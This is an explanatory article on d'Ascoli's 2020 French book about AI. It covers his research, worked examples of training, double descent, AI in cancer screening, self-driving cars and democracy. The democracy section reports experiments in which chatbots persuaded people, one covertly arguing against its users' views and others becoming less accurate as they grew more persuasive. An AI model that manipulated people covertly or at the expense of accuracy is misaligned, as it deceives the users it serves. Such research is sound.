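# Stéphane d'Ascoli's "Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle" (2020): content and reception

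## Who wrote the book, how was it published and how was it received?

*Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle* ("Understanding the artificial intelligence revolution") is a popular science book in French by Stéphane d'Ascoli. It came out in 2020, when he, a physicist by training, was two years into a doctorate on machine learning in Paris. On his homepage as a doctoral student, he wrote that he loved explaining science to a wide audience and had written his books for that purpose.

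The publisher of *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle* was First, the Paris house that also publishes the French "For Dummies" guides. D'Ascoli's curriculum vitae lists the book as "First, 2020", without a month. Barnes & Noble sells it as an eBook for $11.99 and gives no page count. Other French books on artificial intelligence appeared at about the same time. Some discussed the fear that machines will come to dominate humans, including Julia's *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* (2019), also from First, and Guerraoui and Hoang's *Turing à la plage* (2020).

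The publisher's description, which Barnes & Noble reproduces, opens with a promise to show how AI works and how it has entered every part of daily life. A run of questions follows. In English, and in their original order, they are:

- How does Netflix work out our tastes?
- How does Google Translate work?
- Can an algorithm paint like Van Gogh?
- Can AI defeat cancer?
- Does AI threaten democracy?
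- What is an algorithm?
- How does facial recognition work?
- How does Siri understand our questions?
- Will AI really be able to drive our cars?

The bookseller's page lists nine complete questions and a tenth that breaks off after its first words. Four of the nine are about how a familiar product or technique works (Netflix, Google Translate, facial recognition, Siri). Another four (Van Gogh, cancer, democracy, cars) are about what AI can do or what it might do to us. Explaining the mechanism only partly answers these. For example, a reader can understand how a program spots a tumour on a scan without knowing whether it will save many lives. The only definition in the list, that of an algorithm, comes sixth. This order makes sense for selling a book, since Netflix is more likely to attract readers than a definition, but the chapters may well follow a different one.

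The account of the book here relies on this description alone, because the bookseller's page has no extract or table of contents. The description shows which questions the publisher used to present the book, but not how d'Ascoli answered them. The explanations of the technology that follow are additions for the reader.

This section uses a few technical terms. An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output, and is often compared to a cooking recipe. Machine learning means building a program by adjusting it to examples instead of writing all its rules by hand. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms the result. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.

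The weights in those sums are the main kind of parameter, the numbers inside a model that training repeatedly adjusts to reduce the model's error on examples. The goal is generalisation, meaning good performance on cases outside the training examples. A facial recognition program that worked only on the photographs used to train it would be useless at an airport.

### From black holes to neural networks

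D'Ascoli came to AI from physics. He took a bachelor's degree in physics in 2016 and a master's in theoretical physics at the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris in 2018, and he worked with NASA on black hole mergers. In 2018 he began a doctorate supervised by Giulio Biroli at the ENS and Levent Sagun at the Paris laboratory of Facebook AI Research (FAIR). D'Ascoli describes its main subject as why very large networks generalise at all. He approached this question with tools from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains how large bodies behave through the statistics of their particles.

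Some of his other research from those years is closer to the questions in the description. In 2020 he published a paper with Alice Coucke, Francesco Caltagirone and others on generating text for "closed-domain" dialogue systems, which handle requests within a fixed range of topics. Voice assistants face a similar problem when they have to recognise the same request in different wordings. He also worked on ConViT, an image-recognition model that combines the designs of the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, and the transformer, which learns which parts of its input to relate to which others.

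So he was writing about techniques close to his own work when he covered Siri and facial recognition. He probably wrote about cancer and democracy as a well-informed outsider, since the recent papers on his doctoral homepage all concern machine learning itself, not medicine or politics. Writing outside one's field is normal in a popular book of this range, but it means his credentials lend more weight to some of the answers than to others.

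On his homepage, he also mentions an interest in "bio-inspired" alternatives to backpropagation. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training a neural network, passes the error at the output back through the layers to work out how each parameter should change. It is doubtful that a brain does anything like this, so some researchers look for learning rules that a brain could plausibly use.

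D'Ascoli later studied the brain more directly at Meta, formerly Facebook. Meta's profile page *Stéphane d'Ascoli* lists two papers from 2022 on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits given numbers, and two from February 2025 on language and the brain. In one of the 2025 papers, d'Ascoli and six colleagues, including Jarod Levy and Jean-Rémi King, worked on decoding text from the brain activity of people who were typing, using a method that requires no surgery. The other is about how the brain produces language through a hierarchy of processes that leads from a thought to the action that expresses it. Both appeared about five years after the book, so they don't show what it contains.

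### Reception

Web searches, including searches on the reader sites Babelio and Goodreads, found no reviews, interviews or reader ratings for the book. The searches did not cover newspaper archives or the main French library catalogues, which may contain notices of it.

Arthur Touati, a mathematician, later wrote a book with d'Ascoli. In an interview published by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, *Writing a popular science book during one's thesis* (2021), he recalls that d'Ascoli had already written a book for their publisher, which then suggested that he write another, on relativity. The publisher presumably liked working with d'Ascoli, but this is weak evidence about sales and no evidence about what readers thought. Touati also does not name the earlier book, which could have been either of two books d'Ascoli had written by then.

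### The other popular books

The second candidate is *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour* ("Artificial intelligence in 5 minutes a day"). D'Ascoli's curriculum vitae dates it to 2020, the same year as *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle*, and lists First as the publisher. The edition now in the shops is the second, which a book distributor lists as *Petit livre de l'Intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour, 2e éd*, with a publication date of 7 November 2024. Its sales text opens with a question about what lies behind ChatGPT's feats. OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so the publisher must have written that opening for the new edition. The catalogue entries do not show how much d'Ascoli changed the lessons themselves.

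D'Ascoli's *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour* (2024) is a very small book, about 12 by 9 centimetres and 72 grams, with a lesson for each day. A French defence ministry library catalogue describes it as an illustrated volume of 153 pages with a glossary. The sales text mentions ChatGPT, AlphaGo (the DeepMind program that beat champions at the board game Go), deepfakes, facial recognition, voice assistants and self-driving cars. The last three also appear in the questions that advertise *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle*.

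The fullest list of topics for the small book comes from a Canadian catalogue entry for d'Ascoli's *L'intelligence artificielle en 5 minutes par jour* (2025), which dates the same edition to January 2025. It covers the risks and benefits of AI and its applications, how algorithms work, the rise of deep learning and the collection of data. There are also some more technical items:

- The "three forms of learning" are presumably the ones that Futura, a French science site, sets out. In supervised learning the system learns from examples that come with the right answer. In unsupervised learning it has no such answers and has to find structure in the data. In reinforcement learning it tries things out, and rewards and penalties steer it towards better choices.
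- Bayesian inference is a rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. How far the probability moves depends on how much better one hypothesis predicts the evidence than its rivals do.
- Convolutional networks are the image-processing networks that served as one of the two models for ConViT.
- The Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, asks whether a person exchanging written messages with a machine can tell it from a human being.

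This list describes a later edition of a different book, so it can't be relied on as a description of *Comprendre la révolution de l'intelligence artificielle*. The two books have the same author, their first editions appeared in the same year, and their advertised topics overlap, so some of their explanations are probably similar.

The relativity book that First had suggested became *Voyage au cœur de l'espace-temps* ("Journey to the heart of space-time"), which d'Ascoli and Touati published in 2021. The two had met as students at the ENS. Touati says that they chose to write together because relativity was where their fields crossed, and that they wrote the book during two lockdowns, which they spent in the same place. Like the AI book's sales text, the one for this book includes a series of short questions. In the audiobook version, these include whether time always passes at the same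 speed, where gravity comes from and what a black hole looks like. In the only listener review on Audible's Canadian site, from July 2022, the listener found the audiobook very good overall and wanted to learn more.

Touati's interview also gives the best available account, though second-hand, of how d'Ascoli explains things. Touati's example is the equivalence principle, a central idea of Einstein's theory of gravity. He says that for d'Ascoli, it is a new way of stating that all objects fall at the same speed. Touati prefers the mathematical statement that around any point there is a coordinate system in which the "Christoffel symbols" vanish. He adds, surely as a joke, that he finds this more concrete.

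The two versions are more similar than they seem, because d'Ascoli starts from a consequence that anyone can picture and Touati starts from the property of the equations that produces it. Christoffel symbols are numbers that describe how a coordinate system bends and stretches from place to place. In Einstein's theory, the acceleration of a freely falling body is a sum of terms that each contain one of these symbols. If all the symbols are zero at a point, the acceleration there is also zero, and the body moves as if gravity were absent. The equation doesn't include the body's mass, so heavy and light objects fall alike.

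With non-scientists, Touati is gentler than his remark about Christoffel symbols suggests. He appeals to the plane geometry everyone learned at school and likes to tell the history of the ideas. In the Institut Polytechnique de Paris interview, he describes the Moon as travelling in a straight line through a curved space. It is hard to judge how much of this approach d'Ascoli shares, because only Touati, his co-author, speaks in the interview. The one example that concerns d'Ascoli, falling objects, begins with something the reader already knows, as do the questions about Netflix and Siri.

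## How does the book explain machine learning to lay readers?

Questions about familiar products, like those in the publisher's description, make the teaching easier. Someone who uses Netflix or Siri knows what goes in and what comes out, so the author only has to explain the step in between. *Deepmath*, a French textbook on neural networks by Bodin and Recher, instead starts with calculus and the computation of a network's weights, and reaches ChatGPT only in the last part. D'Ascoli knew the classroom approach too, since he was a teaching assistant on a graduate deep learning course at the ENS in late 2019. Without an extract from his book, it is unclear which analogies he chose or how much mathematics he used.

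A drawback of starting from products is that Netflix, Siri and Google Translate look like separate inventions, so a reader may not notice that engineers built them all with the same procedure, training. A popular book has to explain training at least once, and the Netflix question is a good place to do it because the arithmetic is short.

### Predicting a rating

In 2006 Netflix published a set of customer ratings that, according to O'Reilly's *Recommender Systems as a Collaborative Form of ASI*, covered 17,770 films and hundreds of thousands of customers. Even 200,000 customers could give more than 3.5 billion ratings, but most people rate only a tiny share of a catalogue. The task is to fill in the missing ratings.

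One successful solution gives every customer and every film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds the results. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, members of the team that won Netflix's competition on these data, described the approach in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009).

In an invented example that is not from the book, the first number stands for comedy and the second for suspense. A user with the numbers (2, 0.5) mostly likes comedies, and a film with the numbers (0.5, 2) is mostly suspense. The predicted rating is 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The user gives the film 3, so the error is 1.

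Training uses that error to correct the film's numbers. Each of them moves by 0.1 × the error × the user's matching number. The first rises by 0.2 and the second by 0.05, which gives (0.7, 2.05) and a new prediction of 2.425. Repeating the correction brings the prediction closer and closer to 3:

| Corrections made | Film's numbers | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 2.05 | 2.425 | 0.575 |
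| 2 | 0.815, 2.079 | 2.669 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 0.881, 2.095 | 2.810 | 0.190 |

The comedy number moves more because this user's prediction depends on it four times as much. The rule is called gradient descent. It calculates how steeply half the squared error changes with each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The 0.1 sets the length of the step. With 0.5 instead, the first correction would overshoot to 4.125, and each later one would miss by more than the one before.

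A real system also corrects the user's numbers, and it goes through millions of ratings many times. Nobody labels a number "comedy". Training finds whatever numbers reduce the error, and they may not match any genre a viewer would recognise.

The program can generalise to films the user hasn't seen because a film's numbers also reflect other people's ratings. It can't do this for a new film or a new customer, because it has no data about them. This "cold start" problem was one of the starting points for *Netflix, une boîte noire dans une boîte noire* (Buranello, Negre and Rouchier, 2026), a study of how the films and series a viewer picks affect later recommendations. By then, Netflix had mostly stopped using the method of 2009. The company replaced star ratings with a thumbs up or down in 2017, and in 2025 its engineers described a large model that they train on viewing histories, much as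 others train language models on text.

### From two numbers to a network

A unit in a neural network also multiplies and adds, and then applies a function to the total. *Les réseaux de neurones*, course notes from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, gives an example with five inputs. The unit multiplies them by weights of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, adds up the results, and adds a constant, the "bias", of 11. If the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the total is 141. If every input is −1, the total is −29. The function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit outputs 141 in the first case and 0 in the second.

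Without that last step, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. A hundred layers of pure multiplication and addition can do nothing that one layer can't. D'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, explain that a network without the non-linear step may have a great many parameters, but only as many independent ones as it has inputs. With ReLU, many layers are no longer equivalent to one, because a unit can output zero for some inputs and respond to others, and later layers can combine those responses into more complicated ones.

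Training a network follows the same rule as the film example, but most parameters sit in the middle of the network and affect the output only through later layers. Backpropagation accounts for this. In a chain of two weights, again with invented numbers, an input of 1 is multiplied by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 0.5, so the output is 1. The right answer is 2, so the error is 1.

The second weight acts on a value of 2, so its correction is 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2. The first weight acts on the input, 1, but its effect passes through the second weight, which halves it, so its correction is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The weights become 2.05 and 0.7, and the output rises to 1.435. In a deeper network, the procedure repeats this multiplication layer by layer from the output back to the input and reuses each result, so one backward pass is enough to correct millions of parameters.

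### Faces, speech, translation and painting

With training explained, most of what remains in the other questions is a choice of inputs, outputs and error.

For facial recognition, the network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, the coordinates of a point. Photographs of the same person should give points close together. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, in *FaceNet* (2015), used 128 numbers per face. They trained their network on three photographs at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and the error fell to zero only when the first photograph was closer to its match than to the stranger by a fixed margin. To recognise a face, a program measures the distance between two points and accepts the match if it is below a threshold. On a phone, a looser threshold locks out the owner less often but lets in more strangers. Adding a user requires no retraining, because the phone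 only has to store one more point. In 2026 systems still compared points this way, although researchers had found better ways to measure error during training and often used transformers instead of convolutional networks.

Siri originally had to turn sound into text and then text into a request. The software cuts a recording into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures the strength of each frequency. A neural network then estimates which speech sounds each slice contains, and a search finds a sequence of words that fits both the sounds and ordinary usage, which is needed to tell "two" from "too". Hinton, Deng and colleagues reported in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that neural networks recognized speech sounds better than the statistical models then in use.

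The second part turns "wake me at seven" into an action (set an alarm) and a detail (7:00). By 2026 a single network could convert sound directly to text, as OpenAI's Whisper had done since 2022, and language models could interpret a request without a fixed list of actions.

Translation is harder to fit into this scheme because both the input and the output vary in length. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used one network to compress an English sentence into 8,000 numbers and another to produce a French sentence from them one word at a time, with each word becoming part of the input for the next. During training, the error was large whenever the network gave a low probability to the word the human translator had used. Compressing a long sentence into a fixed number of values loses detail, so *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning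 to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) let the second network draw on different parts of the original sentence for each new word. This mechanism, called "attention", became the core of the transformer in 2017.

Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016, so a book from 2020 could describe such a system as current. The technique has since spread far beyond translation. Delahaye (2024), in *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, points out that researchers first developed large language models for translation. By 2026, translation was one of many tasks that general-purpose chatbots could do.

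Painting like Van Gogh uses the same machinery in an unusual way. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), took a network that could already recognise objects and left its weights alone. They started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels to reduce the sum of two errors:

- The content error compares how units deep in the network respond to the new image and to a photograph. It is small when the same objects appear in the same places.
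- The style error compares which units tend to respond together in the new image and in a painting, wherever in the picture they do so. This captures colours and brushwork but ignores the layout.

Giving the style error more weight produces more swirls and a less recognisable photograph. In *Le Monde*, Tual (2015) reported that the program could apply the style of Picasso or Van Gogh to any photo in less than an hour, and that it "learned" this style by analysing the artists' canvases. This is a loose use of "learned", since one painting is enough and no parameter of the network changes. The program imitates the surface of Van Gogh's work, but the person who supplies the photograph chooses the subject. By 2026, image generators that work from a written description had largely replaced such programs.

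### Why do very large networks generalise?

The networks above often have far more parameters than training examples, so by the traditional account they should work badly. D'Ascoli was researching this problem when the book came out, but none of the complete questions in the description on Barnes & Noble's site is about it.

According to that account, a model with too few parameters can't capture the pattern in the data, while one with too many overfits, meaning that it memorises the examples, mistakes included, and does badly on new cases. As a model grows, its error on new cases (the test error) should fall and then rise in a U shape. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) recounts Zhang and colleagues' finding that large networks can fit training data even when the labels are random. Nothing in random labels carries over to new cases, so a network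 that fits them has memorised them. The puzzle is why networks that can memorise do well on real labels.

D'Ascoli took part in one of the early experiments on the question. Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, trained networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They reduced each 784-pixel image to 10 numbers and used networks with five hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They varied the width of these layers from 1 unit to 3,000 and trained on 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 images. The narrowest network has 21 parameters and the widest about 36 million, or about 700 for every image in the largest training set.

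As the networks grew, the test error fell at first, which the traditional account predicts, and then rose to a sharp peak. Past the peak, it slowly fell again and kept falling. This pattern is now known as double descent. The peak came at the size where a network was just large enough to fit all its training images. Overfitting was severe around that size and weak in much smaller or much larger networks. The peak disappeared when the researchers used the lowest test error each network reached during training instead of the error at the end. Engineers can get much of this benefit by stopping training early.

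The "jamming" in the title comes from the physics of grains. Above a certain density, grains packed into a box no longer fit without pressing against each other. In the analogy, each training example is a constraint, and the parameters provide the room to satisfy it. For networks of ReLU units, Spigler and colleagues calculated that the jamming transition should come at no more than four parameters per example. Real digits needed far fewer parameters than random data, presumably because images of the same digit resemble each other and a network doesn't have to store each one separately.

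This experiment located the peak, and a later paper went further towards explaining it. D'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, studied a two-layer network whose first layer stays at its random starting values, so that only the second layer trains. This is simple enough to solve with methods from statistical physics. They split the test error into four parts:

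test error = label noise + random starting weights + choice of training examples + bias

One term of the error comes from mistakes in the training labels. Two others measure how much the predictions would change with different starting weights or a different sample of examples. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over all of these. At the peak, the terms for label mistakes and starting weights grow without limit unless the training procedure penalises large weights. The terms for sampling and bias stay finite and hardly change beyond the peak.

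Roughly, a network at the threshold is just flexible enough to match every label. It can do so in almost only one way, and one wrong label can distort its predictions everywhere. A larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one with small weights, which makes the predictions less erratic. D'Ascoli and his co-authors also calculated the effect of averaging the predictions of many networks with different random starts. The peak shrinks, and with an unlimited number of networks, the test error past the threshold stays flat however large each network is. In this model, then, making a network larger helps in much the same way as averaging. The result is limited because a first layer that never trains can't learn useful features, and the physicists' method is not a rigorous proof, though the formulas closely matched simulations.

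More training data can also make predictions worse before they improve. In *Triple descent*, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a "teacher" network with random weights to label random inputs of 196 numbers each, added noise to the labels, and trained "student" networks to reproduce them. As the number of training examples grew, the students' error on new inputs peaked twice, first at 196 examples, the same as the number of values in each input, and again when the number of examples was close to the number of parameters. Penalising large weights can remove the later peak but has little effect on the earlier one, which comes entirely from noise in the labels.

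Researchers have since disagreed about how much double descent matters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back about three decades before its revival in 2019 and reproduces it in a linear model, so the effect is neither new nor peculiar to neural networks. D'Ascoli and his co-authors had already written in 2020 that a similar peak had been known in simple regression for decades. The 2025 paper suggests that the second descent occurs because larger models that fit the training data equally well can be easier to compress, and in that sense simpler.

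Double descent is also rare in the systems that most people now use. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because early stopping and other standard training practices suppress it. The peak is fairly well understood, at least in simple models, and engineers can usually avoid it. The broader question in d'Ascoli's doctorate is less settled. In 2026, *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* still described the factors that affect generalisation in such networks as "insufficiently understood".

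## What does the book say about AI's limits, social effects and risks?

The questions that First used to advertise the book include whether AI can defeat cancer, whether it will really be able to drive our cars and whether it threatens democracy. Barnes & Noble's page for the book doesn't give d'Ascoli's answers. He had little evidence in 2020, because most of the large trials and driving records came later.

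### Can AI defeat cancer?

Around 2020, researchers mostly tested cancer-detecting programs on old scans. In *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues ran Google's neural network on mammograms (breast X-rays) from women whose later diagnoses they knew. On American images, its rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than the original radiologists' rate, and its rate of false alarms was 5.7 points lower. On British images, the gains were only 2.7 and 1.2 points.

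In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) gave another program the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women who had developed cancer between screenings. The program scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10, and two radiologists checked whether it had marked the right place. The study can suggest how many missed cancers a program might catch, but it can't measure false alarms because every woman in it had cancer.

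Lång later led a randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). According to the cancer news site ecancer, it involved over 100,000 women in Sweden and was the first of its kind. Half of the women had the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, according to Lund University, a program marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and assigned a second reader only to mammograms with the highest risk score, 10. Radiologists still decided whom to call back.

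The early results were promising but not conclusive. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. False positives were 1.5% in both groups. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group, though this does not measure the hours radiologists worked.

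With all the women included, the difference in detection became clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, then added what happened over the following two years:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
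| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught. Specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly cleared.

The trial can't show that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, though the ecancer report presents the difference that way. The difference comes to about 11 women in 53,000, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a fifth. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was appreciably worse than standard reading, and it was not. Their conclusion that hospitals "may" consider adopting it is reasonable on that evidence, especially where radiologists are scarce.

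The table also shows why finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean reducing the harm from cancer. With AI support, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between screenings. Most of the extra tumours must therefore be ones that would have come to light at the next screening or later, or that would never have caused trouble. Doctors call detecting the second kind overdiagnosis, and it harms women because they still go through treatment. It also raises the sensitivity figure as much as detecting dangerous tumours does.

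*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, is more hopeful. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel interprets as a sign of real benefit. The panel may be right, but a slow tumour that would never have spread could look much the same. Fewer cancers at the next screening round would be better evidence.

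Finding a dangerous tumour earlier helps only if treatment works better at that stage. Suppose a woman would notice a lump at 66 and die at 70. If a program finds the tumour when she is 62 but earlier treatment works no better, she still dies at 70, yet her recorded survival after diagnosis rises from four years to eight. Researchers therefore judge screening by deaths, which the MASAI papers do not report. Earlier randomised trials did find that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer, so better reading of the scans would plausibly save some more lives.

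No program can find a tumour that the image doesn't show. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some grew too fast for screening to catch or were invisible on the mammogram. The paper's trial used a program to pick out women with clear mammograms who might benefit from an MRI scan, and the scans found 36 cancers in 559 women.

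Generalisation is also a problem when a program moves to a new hospital, where it may need adjusting even if it scored well on old data. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) covers a newer Google system in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, it caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the scan. When they ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect care, the new images differed so much from the old ones that they had to reset the score at which it flags a woman.

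Using AI may also make doctors less skilled. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may explain part of the drop.

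### Will AI really be able to drive our cars?

Cars could already drive themselves on at least some streets by October 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in Arizona. It was much harder to say whether such cars were safe. Waymo's own report on its Arizona driving that year covered 6.1 million miles, but only 65,000 of them were without a human driver on board.

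In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same rate, r, the chance that it would cover n miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than people, this chance must be no more than 5%, so the fleet must drive at least 3/r miles, or about 275 million, without a death. Waymo's driverless total in 2020 was about 1/4,000 of that distance.

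Injuries are more common than deaths, so they provide enough data for a comparison sooner. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human drivers in the same areas (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, 2025). Up to January 2025, the Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The uncertainty range for the first figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because serious crashes are rare.

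Waymo later reported a 91% reduction in serious crashes, based on 127 million miles driven up to September 2025. It also counted more than 14 million rides in 2025. By then it was carrying the public in Atlanta as well.

Waymo employees compiled these comparisons, which is a reason for some caution, but American companies have to report such crashes to the federal road safety agency, so outsiders can check the counts. The choice of human benchmark is easier to dispute, because human drivers often don't report minor collisions and Waymo has to. That difference would make Waymo look worse unless the researchers overcorrect for it. The evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, where they operate, is strong, but so far the evidence on deaths is weaker.

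An average crash rate can also hide the fact that cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same time. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers would have handled those junctions in many different ways, some of them badly.

The publisher's question was about "our" cars, and a taxi fleet is easier to automate. The company picks the streets, maintains the sensors and has staff who can give guidance when a car's software can't handle a situation. A private car has to go wherever its owner wants, in whatever weather, so Waymo's record doesn't show how well a private car would drive itself.

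### Does AI threaten democracy?

French readers would have met this question in the press when the book came out. In March 2020, the weekly La Vie ran a feature titled *Intelligence artificielle Sommes-nous encore libres ?* ("Are we still free?"), with examples including facial recognition and "predictive justice", software that forecasts the outcome of court cases. The magazine's concern was that algorithms that collect and analyse personal data threaten people's freedom and independence of thought. In *IA avec ou contre nous* (2021) ("AI with us or against us"), a popular book with a "white book" of AI's benefits and a "black book" of its dangers, Gelin and Guilhem likewise call AI a terribly effective tool for restricting how people think and act.

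The evidence on political persuasion was less alarming. Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments on advertising, leaflets, calls and visits. Its best estimate of their effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. If professionals could hardly change people's votes, an algorithm that only chose who saw which advertisement probably couldn't do much either.

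A social media feed can rank posts with much the same arithmetic that predicts film ratings, but it predicts whether the user will click, comment or keep watching. A post does not rank higher for being true. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The change had no significant effect on polarisation.

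A more targeted change did have an effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X. About ten days of this shifted users' feelings towards the opposing party by around 2 points on a 100-point scale. The two results are compatible, because showing posts in chronological order doesn't remove the hostile ones.

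Chatbots have changed the question more than feeds have, because they can respond to a user's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

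In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people can say in a survey that they changed their minds without giving anything up.

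Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. One chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

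The covert chatbot had to wait for an opening, and someone who rarely asks about economic policy would hear few of its arguments, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding the intention made it less persuasive. It is evidence against the fear that an assistant could quietly reverse its users' political views through everyday use, though an effect of 1 point across a whole electorate could still decide a close vote. The 21-point effect is more worrying, but a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Many people also hold weaker views on a single economic policy than on which party to vote for, so the effect on votes is probably smaller.

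### Does the book discuss machines escaping human control?

None of the complete questions in the publisher's description is about machines that escape human control or pursue goals nobody intended. The last question is cut off after "Quel sera l..." ("What will be the..."), and the book may cover the subject even if the publisher didn't advertise it. D'Ascoli's homepage as a doctoral student doesn't mention the risks of AI or its regulation, and web searches found no public statement by him on either subject. The eight talks and posters from 2019 and 2020 on his curriculum vitae are all about the technical side of deep learning.

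Other French popularisers did discuss the fear that wicked robots will seize power. Julia, an engineer who helped create Siri, addressed *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* to people who have this fear. The book's presentation traces it to an "immense malentendu" (huge misunderstanding) at the Dartmouth conference of 1956. It says John McCarthy persuaded his colleagues there to give the name "artificial intelligence" to a field that had nothing to do with intelligence.

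The library record for Guerraoui and Hoang's *Turing à la plage* is more open. According to the record, the book begins with the question of whether algorithms will one day dominate humans. The record describes immense progress and many remaining obstacles, but gives no answer. Hoang's position is clearer from *Le fabuleux chantier* ("The fabulous construction site"), which he wrote with El Mahdi El Mhamdi. According to the summary of a Swiss broadcast, Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), the two expect AI to become a "superintelligence", treat this as a major concern, and aim to make AI "robustly beneficial" before then. Guerraoui did not write *Le fabuleux chantier*, so these views should not all be attributed to his book with Hoang.

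The publisher of a 2020 book by the data scientist Emmanuel Jakobowicz and Jean-Michel Jakobowicz mentions predictions that AI will take control of humanity or even get rid of it, and promises that the book does not take sides for or against AI. Gelin and Guilhem are closer to Julia's view, as they think AI will probably never have a will of its own that is hostile to humans.

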